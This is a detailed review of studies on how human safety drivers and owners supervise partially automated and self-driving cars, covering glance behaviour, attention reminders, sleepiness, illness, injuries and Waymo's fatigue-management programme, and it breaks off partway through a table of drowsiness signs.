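Reagan and colleagues followed 29 people who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Most had never driven with adaptive cruise control. The researchers coded what drivers did with their hands, not where they looked, and counted activities such as holding a phone, using the centre screen, eating and grooming. Volvo updated the steering software twice during the project, which split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on these activities on limited-access roads.

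| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Partial automation, weeks 1–2 | Partial automation, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B behaved as the experience theory predicts. At first they were more careful with the automation than without it, but by the end they were less careful with it. This could also explain why Dunn's borrowers showed no overall effect, since a four-week average would combine both periods.

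Group C doesn't quite fit this pattern, because its drivers were busy with other things about a third of the time from the start. Their cars had the latest software, which gave more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. They also drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups, and their trainers had emphasised the system's benefits, whereas earlier trainers had emphasised its limits. Any of these differences may have affected how they behaved. The difference in training is the most interesting one for a company that trains safety drivers, but the study can't separate its effect from those of the others.

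The rise in the first two groups is also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used the automation for one hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's 24.7% is about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks, so one or two long meals could account for it.

Stapel and colleagues found no change in how much drivers turned their heads over the first 12 weeks of use, and no difference between automated driving and an earlier month of purely manual driving. They had hoped to infer attention from head position, but used head movement instead when their software classified it correctly only 69% of the time. A driver can glance down at a phone with hardly any head movement, so these results are weak evidence that attention didn't change.

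Stapel and colleagues found that once drivers had access to automation, their head movements during manual highway driving differed from those in the month before. They suggest that drivers may have chosen to drive manually for reasons connected with attention. If people switch the automation off when traffic gets difficult, the two modes are used in different traffic, and a simple comparison will exaggerate the effect of the automation. Safety drivers mostly don't have that choice, because their job is to keep the system running in difficult traffic.

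### Tesla owners

Experienced users seem to change their behaviour as soon as they turn partial automation on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports on 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they engaged Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, the share of glances that went down or to the centre console rose above 18%, and hands-free driving rose by 32%. A vigilance decrement takes minutes to develop, so it can't explain a change this abrupt. Drivers seem instead to wait deliberately for the car to take over before they pick up the phone.

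*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used 290 moments when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off, with no emergency. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than after the driver had taken over, and driving-related glances, such as mirror checks, were less frequent. Glances down or to the centre console were the longest, and 22% of them exceeded 2 seconds.

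That 22% is far above the 4% in the Swedish data, but the Swedish figure covers every look away from the path, including quick mirror checks that pull the percentage down, while the Tesla figure covers only looks in the directions where phones and screens usually are. The Tesla figure also comes from the moments around a disengagement, when a driver about to take over may behave differently from one partway through a long cruise. Even so, the fall in mirror checks is a bad sign, because a supervisor who stops checking the mirrors won't know which lane is free when the car needs to swerve.

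### When Super Cruise hands back control

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied what drivers do when the system disengages on its own. Fourteen people near Boston each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 for a month. Its Super Cruise system allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and tracks the direction of the driver's head with a camera. Over 5,514 miles, the system disengaged 265 times, for reasons such as construction zones and faults in the automation. The researchers could see the driver's eyes and hands well enough to analyse 187 of these events.

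The share of glances that went to the road fell from 83% in the five seconds before a disengagement to 68% in the five seconds after it, while the share that went to the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel rose from 8% to 27%. Mirrors were a separate category, so counting them as part of the road could only raise the 83%.

After the disengagement, drivers switched rapidly between the road and the display, apparently trying to find out what the car was doing. Their looks at the road got shorter. The longest 15% lasted more than about 6.6 seconds before the disengagement and more than 1.8 seconds after it. Looks away from the road did not get longer. Glances towards the lap and centre console fell from 5% to 2%, so drivers were putting other activities aside, not becoming distracted in the usual sense.

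Drivers looked at the car's display just when they needed to watch the road. A sound or spoken message could give them the same information without drawing their eyes away. This also applies to test vehicles, where a safety driver may have a screen showing what the automated driving system (ADS) has detected. Having a co-driver read that screen aloud would probably help more than improving the screen.

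Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time before the system disengaged. They took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering with no hands on the wheel, compared with 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. In 89% of disengagements the car kept controlling its own speed, which made the handover easier than after a complete failure.

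Super Cruise disengaged about once every 21 miles and alerted the driver each time, so its users got regular reminders that the system had limits. A safety driver in a mature test vehicle might go thousands of miles without such a reminder, and may get no warning before something goes wrong. Complacency could easily be worse among safety drivers than in the Cadillac data.

### What attention reminders do

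Many cars with partial automation warn drivers who seem to have stopped supervising. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these warnings during a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light on the centre screen. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

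The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, or one about every three miles. They stopped 98% of them at the first, silent stage. Around these silent reminders, drivers divided their looking time like this:

| | Road, including mirrors | Centre screen | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds before | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| During the reminder | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| 10 seconds after | 74% | 17% | 9% |

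Silent reminders appear on the centre screen, so drivers looked there. This immediately took about a fifth of their looking time away from the road, and afterwards they watched the road no more than they had before the reminder. In about half of these cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect it.

Over the month, silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking off the road, not counting looks at the screen, was 9 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the consequences became annoying.

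Lockouts, the most severe consequence, may have worked best. Four drivers had all 16 lockouts, one driver had 12 of them, and only one lockout happened in the last week. But the researchers coded behaviour only around reminders, and they couldn't code the driver's gaze for about a third of the silent ones, so the study can't show whether people watched the road less over whole trips.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

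Reminders that track the driver's eyes worked better on a Swedish test track than reminders that sense the steering wheel, as would be expected. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or on driving automation. Each participant supervised a car that followed another car almost faultlessly for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to react. The obstacle had also been visible on a bend 14 seconds before the participant's car reached it.

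In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once. The driver who looked away longest gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The second experiment gave 16 people a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility. A researcher in the back seat watched each driver's face on video and triggered a reminder whenever the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or for too much of a 12-second period. This time nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds, and the typical share of off-road glances over 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. But when the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, six of the 16 people didn't stop it. After 30 minutes the car did not brake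 for the rubbish bag, and five people hit it.

In the third experiment, 60 people took a half-hour class, usually days before the drive. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and watched videos of what to do. Half had to keep their hands on the wheel during the drive. Sixteen people hit the obstacle, nine with the hands-on rule and seven without it, but the difference was not reliable.

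Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 people (28%) crashed, even though the reminders had made them look at the path more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, they looked at it 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. In the second experiment, all five people who crashed looked at the path throughout the last five seconds.

Victor and colleagues think the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, because it had dealt with everything else, and realised too late that it wouldn't. Several said afterwards that they had been about to act but had waited for the car. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. If Victor and colleagues are right, half an hour of smooth driving influenced the drivers who crashed more than an explicit warning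 in a classroom.

The explanation is probably right for many of the drivers who crashed, but the evidence is more mixed than the phrase "eyes on threat" suggests. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, against 7% of those who didn't, so looking away evidently still mattered. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, though their eyes had been on the path when it was visible earlier, which sounds at least partly like a failure to see. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, when having trusted the car was a convenient explanation for hitting something.

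The setting may have inflated the number of crashes. Participants knew they were in an experiment, with two test leaders in the car, and some reasoned that hitting the target wouldn't be dangerous. No group drove manually, so nobody knows how many attentive drivers would have hit a rubbish bag that appeared three seconds ahead. With only 76 participants, the result is consistent with a true crash rate of about 18% to 38%.

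Safety drivers are better prepared than someone who has taken a half-hour class, and their job is to expect mistakes. But they also see far more than half an hour of good driving, so telling them once about the system's limits is unlikely to be enough. A simple rule about when to act would help more, such as taking over whenever the vehicle hasn't begun to slow by the point where the driver would have braked. Drivers with such a rule would be less likely to wait to see whether the car will respond.

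### The pink teddy bear

On the test track, people failed to act on what they saw. *Bears in our midst* (2022), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, tested what drivers notice. About 30 people drove on a highway while a car with a large pink teddy bear fixed to its back overtook them several times. Afterwards the researchers asked them what they remembered. Drivers who were used to partial automation and had it switched on remembered the bear best, while people using it for the first time did worse.

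Automation probably frees some attention, and what drivers do with it depends on the circumstances. That would reconcile this result with the finding that experienced owners look away more. People who know that researchers are studying them tend to leave their phones alone and give the spare attention to the traffic, whereas drivers on an ordinary commute give more of it to their phones. If so, safety drivers with a strict phone rule and some experience might notice more than a manual driver would. But remembering a bear is easier than judging that a car is about to make a mistake, and it requires no action.

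### Do drivers look away only when it is safe?

Total eyes-off-road time can't distinguish reckless drivers from those who sensibly look away on an empty road and look back when traffic builds up. There is good evidence that drivers do adjust their glances to the situation. Morando and colleagues found that drivers watched the path more when the car in front was within 50 metres, with or without assistance. With assistance on, they also watched it more at night. The same group had earlier found that drivers using adaptive cruise control look back at the road when the car starts to brake. Dunn and colleagues cite early results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which Tesla drivers either anticipated tricky situations or responded to them immediately.

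A car in front raised drivers' attention less when the assistance was on than when they were driving manually, even though they followed more closely with it on, at a typical gap of 1.1 seconds rather than 1.4. Cruise control may react faster than a person when the car ahead brakes, so this could be a reasonable trade, but not if the system fails to detect that car.

Drivers also need a cue to adapt their glances. Brake lights, darkness and the feel of the car slowing all prompt a driver to look up. An ADS that fails to detect a cyclist gives no such cue and may continue as smoothly as before. Without another warning, the driver is as likely to be looking away when the failure begins as at any other moment.

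Long glances then matter more than their number suggests, because each one takes up more time. For glance lengths that follow a lognormal distribution:

share of off-road time in glances over 2 s = 1 − Φ(ln(2 ÷ median) ÷ spread − spread)

A supervisor might look away 16% of the time, with a median glance of 0.8 seconds and a spread of 0.6. Only 6% of these glances would last longer than 2 seconds, but they would make up about 18% of the time spent looking away. About 3% of unannounced failures (16% × 18%) would therefore begin during a long glance, and another 13% during a shorter one.

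In the other 84% of cases, the supervisor is looking at the road when the failure begins, but still has to recognise it and act. On the test track, more than a quarter of drivers didn't act in time, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the path. The two figures come from very different settings, so they can't be combined into a prediction. But they suggest that a company that has already cut long glances may gain more from having supervisors practise takeovers than from reducing eyes-off-road time further.

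## How sleepiness and illness affect supervision

Practising takeovers helps only supervisors who are alert enough to use the practice, and many people come to work short of sleep. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) used a driving simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to test how sleep loss affects supervision. They expected that tired people would stay alert while steering and braking, but would show their tiredness once the car took over.

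### The NASA experiments

The researchers ran three experiments with a total of 59 people, who were ordinary licensed drivers, not safety drivers. The second experiment repeated the first with new people. In the third, another new group listened to music they had chosen.

For two weeks beforehand, the participants kept to their usual habits and wore a wrist monitor that recorded their sleep. They slept about six hours a night on average, although their usual bedtimes and waking times were about seven hours apart. A company that asks its drivers when they went to bed and got up will therefore probably overestimate how long they slept.

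Each participant came to the laboratory once, in the daytime, and did two drives of about 48 minutes each, driving the car themselves in one and supervising a self-driving car in the other. The researchers randomised the order so that about half the participants started with each type of drive, so tiredness from the first drive can't explain the difference between the two.

The simulated road was flat, rural and quiet, and participants saw it on a 32-inch television in a dim, soundproofed room. In both drives they kept their hands on the wheel and pressed a button whenever they saw one of 63 road signs. Three pedestrians crossed the road and three cars braked ahead. The self-driving car handled all six events and never needed help.

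Electrodes near the eyes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which typically appear as a person starts to doze off but do not mean the person is asleep. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) and took a five-minute reaction test, in which a response that took more than half a second counted as a lapse. In each pair of averages below, the first figure is for supervising and the second for driving.

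| | First experiment | Repeat | With music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sleep per night | 5.9 h | 5.9 h | 6.1 h |
| Slow eye movements per drive | 14.5 / 5.0 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 0.8 |
| Sleepiness afterwards (KSS) | 6.9 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 4.7 |
| Reaction time afterwards | 318 / 302 ms | 294 / 273 ms | 265 / 263 ms |
| Lapses afterwards | 2.3 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 |

The differences in eye movements and self-rated sleepiness were statistically significant in all three experiments, and the differences in lapses were significant in the two without music. The difference in reaction time was significant only in the repeat, but the first experiment had reaction data from just nine people.

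In the first experiment, participants had a slow eye movement about every three minutes while supervising and about every ten minutes while driving. The self-rating results are only just significant in each experiment, but finding the same result in three separate groups is fairly convincing.

Flynn-Evans and colleagues report that 36% of participants reacted at least 15 milliseconds more slowly after supervising, which is the average slowing in people with a blood alcohol level of about 0.05%. This slowing is less serious than the comparison suggests, because a car at 25 mph travels only 17 centimetres in 15 milliseconds, and scores on a five-minute test vary from one sitting to the next. The lapses are more worrying, because the same car travels more than five metres in half a second.

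Music may have helped, because the group that listened to it did equally well on the reaction test after both drives, even though the music was off during the test. But the two groups were made up of different people, and nobody in the music group usually slept less than five hours, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the music. The music group still had about seven times as many slow eye movements when supervising as when driving.

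The EEG results are harder to interpret. Flynn-Evans and colleagues found no consistent difference in the strength of brain rhythms between supervising and driving, whereas Scanlon and colleagues found stronger rhythms under automation. Flynn-Evans and colleagues did find less synchronisation during supervision, meaning that the rhythms at four points on the scalp rose and fell together less often. This happened in the slow delta band (1 to 3 cycles a second) in all three experiments, and in the alpha band in the two without music. It could be a sign of fatigue, or people who aren't steering may simply have less to coordinate. The researchers also removed stretches with large eye movements, about a sixth of the recording, which may have included some of the sleepiest moments.

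Nobody had to take over from the car, so the experiments can't show whether the sleepier supervisors would have missed a hazard. They also only partly support the idea of latent sleepiness, which implies that people who sleep less should get sleepier when they supervise. In the repeat experiment, each extra hour of usual sleep was associated with about 38% fewer slow eye movements during supervision. The first experiment showed a weaker, non-significant trend in the same direction, and the music experiment showed no such trend. None of the three included a well-rested group for comparison. Supervising clearly made people sleepier than driving did, but lack of sleep may not fully explain why.

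### Lack of sleep or a dull task?

A better test is to vary how much people have slept. *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021) compared manual driving with partial automation in 89 ordinary drivers on a Swedish motorway, both in the daytime after a full night's sleep and at night without enough sleep.

Driving at night made people much sleepier on every measure, including self-ratings, blink length and eyelid closure. Partial automation made them slightly sleepier still at night, with higher self-ratings, longer blinks and a slower heart rate. Automation had little or no effect in the daytime, when drivers were rested.

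If supervising were enough to make drivers sleepy by itself, the rested drivers should have become sleepier too. The Swedish result therefore supports the idea that automation mostly brings out sleepiness that is already there. It can't separate the effects of lack of sleep from those of the body clock, because only the drivers who were short of sleep drove at night. This hardly matters for a company with night shifts, since its drivers may well have both problems.

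Time spent driving also makes people sleepier, even after a full night's sleep. *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task* compared young people's 50-minute drives after a full night's sleep and after one short night. After the short night, participants felt sleepier, closed their eyes more and weaved more in their lane. All of these signs also increased during the drive, by about as much after a full night as after a short one. Participants drove manually, so the effect may be different for people supervising automated vehicles.

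Passive fatigue seems to depend partly on motivation. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment by Bier and colleagues in which a game-like system rewarded people for driving well. These drivers began to feel tired later and kept to their lane better. Rewards might also help a bored safety driver, but someone who has been awake for 20 hours would still need sleep.

### How quickly supervisors lose alertness

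In the 50-minute study of young drivers, eyelid closure and weaving began to rise after 20 minutes and kept rising until the end. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite two similar results for supervision. On a test track, Kundinger and colleagues found that sleepiness increased over 45 minutes of partial automation. In a simulator, Greenlee and colleagues found that people's reactions slowed over 40 minutes of supervising.

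Scanlon and colleagues' participants had to press a button when a parked car stuck out into their lane. For the first 20 minutes, they tended to respond faster when supervising than when driving, perhaps because they had attention to spare. After that, the advantage disappeared. The overall pattern was only just significant, and there was no reliable difference in any single ten-minute period.

The same participants detected about 99% of the badly parked cars whether they were driving or supervising, even though EEG and eyelid closure indicated more fatigue under automation. They also didn't rate themselves as significantly sleepier after supervising. Measurable fatigue therefore doesn't always lead to missed hazards. But the task was easy, and it was less monotonous than a safety driver's job because a badly parked car appeared roughly every 40 seconds. A small loss of attention is also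 hard to detect when almost everyone scores 99%.

Other simulator studies have found worse performance. Flynn-Evans and colleagues cite an experiment by Saxby and colleagues that compared people who only monitored the automation with people who were driving. In a sudden emergency, those monitoring braked and steered later and were more likely to crash into a van.

Researchers know much less about what happens after the first hour. None of the 20 papers on partial automation that McWilliams and Ward list used a drive longer than 60 minutes, and several used drives of ten minutes or less. Safety drivers may routinely supervise for two hours before a break.

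### Alert drivers in Utah

Researchers at the University of Utah have found much less loss of alertness on real highways. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, studied 71 drivers who had never used partial automation. The participants drove Cadillac, Nissan, Tesla and Volvo cars on two interstate highways near Salt Lake City, with the automation on for some drives and off for others. Each drive lasted about 20 minutes, with short breaks between them.

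The researchers recorded heart rate and heart-rate variability. They also taped a small buzzer to each driver's arm. It vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button as quickly as possible. None of these measures differed significantly between manual driving and partial automation, for younger or older drivers.

Lohani and colleagues call this "extreme evidence" that automation made no difference, which is too strong. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data, and the model without automation did at least 2,500 times better. But the other model also let the effect of automation vary with the car and the driver's age, and a model scores worse on this measure when it includes complications that the data don't need. The evidence against a simple overall effect is probably much weaker. Responses to the buzzer were about 14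 milliseconds slower on average with automation on, although this could easily be chance.

A later Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety did find slower responses. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people new to partial automation, before and after they had commuted in the car for six to eight weeks. In the first session, drivers responded to the buzzer 45 to 48 milliseconds more slowly with automation on. Over both sessions, they missed about 5% of the buzzes with automation and 3% without.

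Strayer and colleagues think the drivers paid more attention to the road under automation, which left less attention for the buzzer. The NASA researchers interpreted slow responses as a loss of alertness. They could both be right, because the NASA participants took their reaction test after the drive, when they had no car to watch. During a drive, a slow response could come from either cause, and Lohani and colleagues acknowledge that drowsiness and fatigue also slow people down on the buzzer task.

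EEG could in principle settle the question, since alpha rhythms tend to strengthen as people disengage from what they are looking at. Strayer and colleagues found no difference in alpha between automated and manual driving. But their alpha measure also didn't reliably distinguish highway driving from sitting in a parked car, so it could have missed a moderate loss of alertness. Their explanation is plausible for people using a new system for the first time, but the data don't prove it.

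After the weeks of commuting, the gap in response times fell from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straighter, busier highway but hardly changed on the winding mountain highway. Strayer and colleagues conclude that experienced drivers paid less attention to the automation where the road was easy. The drivers may also simply have become better at supervising it, so that the task took less effort.

The researchers also filmed the commutes and concluded that automation did not affect fatigue. One day a week, they told drivers to leave the automation off. Drivers showed signs of fatigue, such as yawning and heavy eyelids, no more often with automation on than on these manual days. They showed these signs more often with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but they tended to choose manual driving in heavy traffic or bad weather, which may have kept them awake.

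### Why the studies disagree

It was easy to fall asleep in the NASA simulator because the room was dim, the road was dull, and a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. Simulators probably exaggerate sleepiness, but they can't account for all of it, because partial automation also made tired drivers sleepier on a real motorway in Sweden.

The short drives probably explain part of the difference. The Utah drives ended after about 20 minutes, roughly when the young drivers in the 50-minute study started to show more signs of sleepiness. But most of the vigilance decrement in laboratory tasks occurs in the first 15 minutes, so a 20-minute drive should have been long enough to detect it.

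The Utah drivers also had a researcher sitting beside them and had to answer the buzzer about 15 times a minute. The NASA participants had a researcher in the room who normally didn't speak to them, and they passed a road sign only about every 45 seconds.

Novelty is a weaker explanation. If the drivers had been alert only because the cars were new to them, their EEG should have changed after six to eight weeks of practice, and it didn't. The smaller gap in buzzer responses on the easy road suggests that novelty had some effect. But safety drivers may do the job for years, and nobody in these studies had that much experience.

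Traffic doesn't explain much either. One of the Utah highways carries about nine times as many vehicles a day as the other, but Lohani and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The quieter road has more curves, which may have kept drivers busy.

Sleep is probably the most important difference between the studies. The Utah researchers accepted only people who had slept at least six hours the night before, while the NASA researchers set no minimum and their participants averaged about six hours. The Swedish study varied how much people slept before driving on a real road, and found that automation affected them mainly when they were already tired. A rested safety driver on a busy city street in the daytime may therefore lose little alertness in the first 20 minutes. The evidence is much less reassuring for a tired driver two hours into a night shift on a familiar route.

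### Colds, sleep apnoea and medicines

These experiments give little direct information about illness. Lohani and colleagues excluded people with heart conditions or neurological disorders, and none of Scanlon's participants took medicines that limit driving ability. Flynn-Evans and colleagues accepted any adult with a driving licence, but didn't compare healthy people with ill ones. None of these studies can therefore show how much worse someone supervises with a cold, untreated sleep apnoea or a sedating medicine. At best, we can infer the effects of illness from their results on sleepiness.

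A cold can keep a supervisor awake at night, so they come to work with a sleep debt as well as a headache and a runny nose. Sneezing and wiping their eyes also interrupt their watching for a second or two at a time. Steering keeps a driver with a cold occupied. If the NASA researchers are right, the same person would be noticeably sleepier when supervising.

Sleep apnoea is a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It disrupts the person's rest, often without their knowledge, so someone can spend eight hours in bed and still be sleepy the next day. A rule requiring a minimum number of hours in bed won't catch this. An ordinary driving test might not either, because steering and braking could hide the sleepiness. A company could have candidates supervise a simulated automated vehicle for an hour and monitor their eyelids for signs of sleepiness, which would be closer to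 the job than a driving test.

Some medicines for colds, allergies and pain cause drowsiness, and a driver may take one to be fit for work. A supervisor should be at least as cautious with them as a driver, since the warning on the packet is about driving, which probably keeps people awake better than supervising does. Asking staff to report what they have taken is sensible, but it works only if they don't lose pay for reporting it.

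Researchers could use the NASA design to test directly whether illness harms supervision more than driving. The same people would drive and supervise while they had a cold, and again after they recovered. If illness harms supervision more, the difference between driving and supervising should be larger during the cold. The test should also include failures that participants have to catch, because people who feel sleepy or unwell may still notice hazards.

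### Motion sickness

A safety driver experiences the car's motion more like a passenger than a driver, because the automation controls the steering and braking. Passengers are generally more prone to motion sickness than drivers, partly because they can't anticipate the movement as well. Watching the road helps, so a co-driver who reads a screen or types notes is probably at greater risk than the safety driver, and a safety driver who often looks down at a display loses some of that protection.

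A remote driver has the opposite problem, because the screen shows movement that the body doesn't feel. Large displays and headsets may make this worse. Motion sickness may make the driver look away from the screen. It can also cause drowsiness, which a company could easily attribute to lack of sleep. The sleepiness experiments didn't measure motion sickness or its effects, so they can't be used to estimate how many hazards a sick supervisor would miss.

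### Injuries from sudden braking

Test drivers supervising Waymo and Zoox vehicles suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash. One driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo vehicle braked hard for children in its path. These findings come from an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, based on records from the US workplace safety regulator and summarised in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026).

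BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Zoox drivers described abrupt stops for debris that didn't exist, and others when the whole automated system shut down. Even an attentive supervisor can't brace for a stop that has no visible cause. Zoox told reporters that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven, and Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles with human operators. Neither article gives the hours worked, so we can't use them to compare this injury rate with those of other driving jobs.

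The articles don't report how well anyone supervised after being hurt, but some of the injuries could affect the work. A driver with whiplash may find it painful to turn their head and check a side street, and strong painkillers can make them drowsy. Richman also describes a Waymo that unexpectedly backed up. Its steering wheel turned fast, caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Drivers keep their hands close to the wheel so that they can take over quickly, which also exposes them to this kind of injury. After one, a driver might reasonably keep their hands further away, and would then take longer to steer when the car makes a mistake.

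## Google's 2012–2013 staff trial and Waymo's fatigue programme

In 2012 Google's self-driving car project, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo, lent automated cars to Google employees and filmed them supervising the cars on the way to work. Google had trained these employees, set rules for them and monitored them by camera, so they were closer to safety drivers than most car owners are. The trial went badly enough that Google stopped developing the product. Waymo still needs people to supervise its test cars, and in 2022 it published a programme for keeping these supervisors alert.

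### The freeway trial

The volunteers had not helped develop the system. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they each drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had to watch the road the whole time, much as drivers using partial automation must today. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022) report in *Waymo’s Fatigue Risk Management Framework* that the volunteers' two-hour training covered what the system could and couldn't do.

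The volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they were on camera. Crider (2020) reports that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said dozens of employees with long highway commutes took part. They could take their hands off the wheel, but Google would take the car back from anyone who stopped paying attention.

The staff who tried the system liked it. They all told Google that it made the commute less stressful and tiring, and one woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But the video showed one person turning round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Waymo showed some of the footage to reporters in 2017. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph.

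Favaro and colleagues add that the footage showed microsleeps lasting only seconds and some people sleeping for long periods. By the end, every participant had clearly been inattentive at least once. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15 minutes, a pattern evident within two weeks.

Long sessions also give people more time to do something incautious, so some of the gap would exist even if they were equally careful throughout. If incautious behaviour came at a constant rate, the gap would require this ratio of session lengths:

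ln(1 − 0.66) ÷ ln(1 − 0.11) ≈ 9.3

The long sessions would have had to last about nine times as long as the short ones, for example 93 minutes compared with ten. That is a large difference for commutes, so people probably did become less careful as the drive went on. But the result comes from a footnote that doesn't give the number of sessions or define "incautious". People with long commutes may also have been more tired to begin with.

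A camera and the threat of losing the car weren't enough to keep the staff attentive. They may still have helped, but Google didn't run the trial without them, so there is no comparison. It's also unclear how quickly anyone reviewed the video, and a penalty weeks later deters less than a phone call the same day.

### Why Google dropped driver supervision

Krafcik told reporters that the company's findings were "pretty scary" and that people struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". He said the company decided, a couple of days after the napping incident, to work only on cars that need no human intervention. Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* (2019) also reports that Google shut the project down after an employee fell asleep while the car was travelling at about 55 mph.

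Krafcik joined in 2015, after the company had made the decision. Waymo's 2015 account describes a more gradual process and doesn't mention a sleeping driver. The team considered features to keep drivers engaged, and looked at research on how long people take to regain control. Drivers needed five to eight seconds in one study, and some took up to 17 seconds in another, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel almost 500 metres. The team also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

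The trial is good evidence that two hours of training and a signed promise don't keep drivers attentive. It doesn't rule out a design that would, because Google gave up before testing any of the features it had considered. Waymo also has a commercial reason to publicise the story, since several of its competitors sell systems that drivers must supervise.

### A test driver asleep in Mountain View

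In June 2018 a Waymo minivan crashed into the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California, with a lone safety driver on board. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says the driver appeared to doze off after about an hour. His foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the automated driving system (ADS). He did not respond to the bell signalling that the car was now in manual mode, or to another sound that followed. Nobody was hurt.

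Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* adds that Waymo had recently cut its crews from two people to one, and that the car did not actively monitor the driver's alertness. Waymo then put two people in the car on night shifts. At a company meeting about the crash, someone asked whether drivers spent too long on the road and was told that drivers could take a break whenever they needed one.

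### Self-ratings

Favaro and colleagues describe twenty countermeasures against fatigue in Waymo's programme. Other companies employ Waymo's safety drivers, whom Waymo calls autonomous specialists. BGR reports that one of these employers is the transport company Transdev. Much of the programme is therefore advice to employers about what they "may" or "should" do, and it is often hard to tell which measures are in daily use.

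When specialists start or resume supervising, they fill in a short online survey that asks how sleepy they have been over the past five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS). If they rate themselves 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or above, Waymo advises them to consider a break and then fill in the survey again. If the rating hasn't improved, a supervisor may contact them.

This is a cautious threshold, two levels below the European Union's limit for drowsiness warnings in cars. Many of the NASA participants would have reached it after supervising a single drive.

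The survey's timing is a weakness because people rate how they felt during a break just after returning from it. If they become sleepy an hour later, the survey won't record it until they next resume.

Waymo recommends that employers not use the survey to judge performance, to discourage people from hiding their sleepiness. That should help, but the supervisor still sees the answers, and a specialist who wants to keep driving has a reason to report 5 instead of 6.

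### Cameras and human raters

A camera facing the specialist tracks head movements, eye movements and eye closure. If the software detects fatigue or distraction, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends the video to several remote raters, who judge it independently. Raters also check specialists periodically. If one rater rates a specialist's fatigue as high, a supervisor should act immediately while other raters check that rating.

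The raters can't tell whether a clip is a routine check or one that the software has flagged, so they have no reason to expect a drowsy driver. Their judgement counts as the final assessment. Favaro and colleagues give examples of the signs they look for:

| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Not drowsy | Fast blinks, short glances around, occasional movement |
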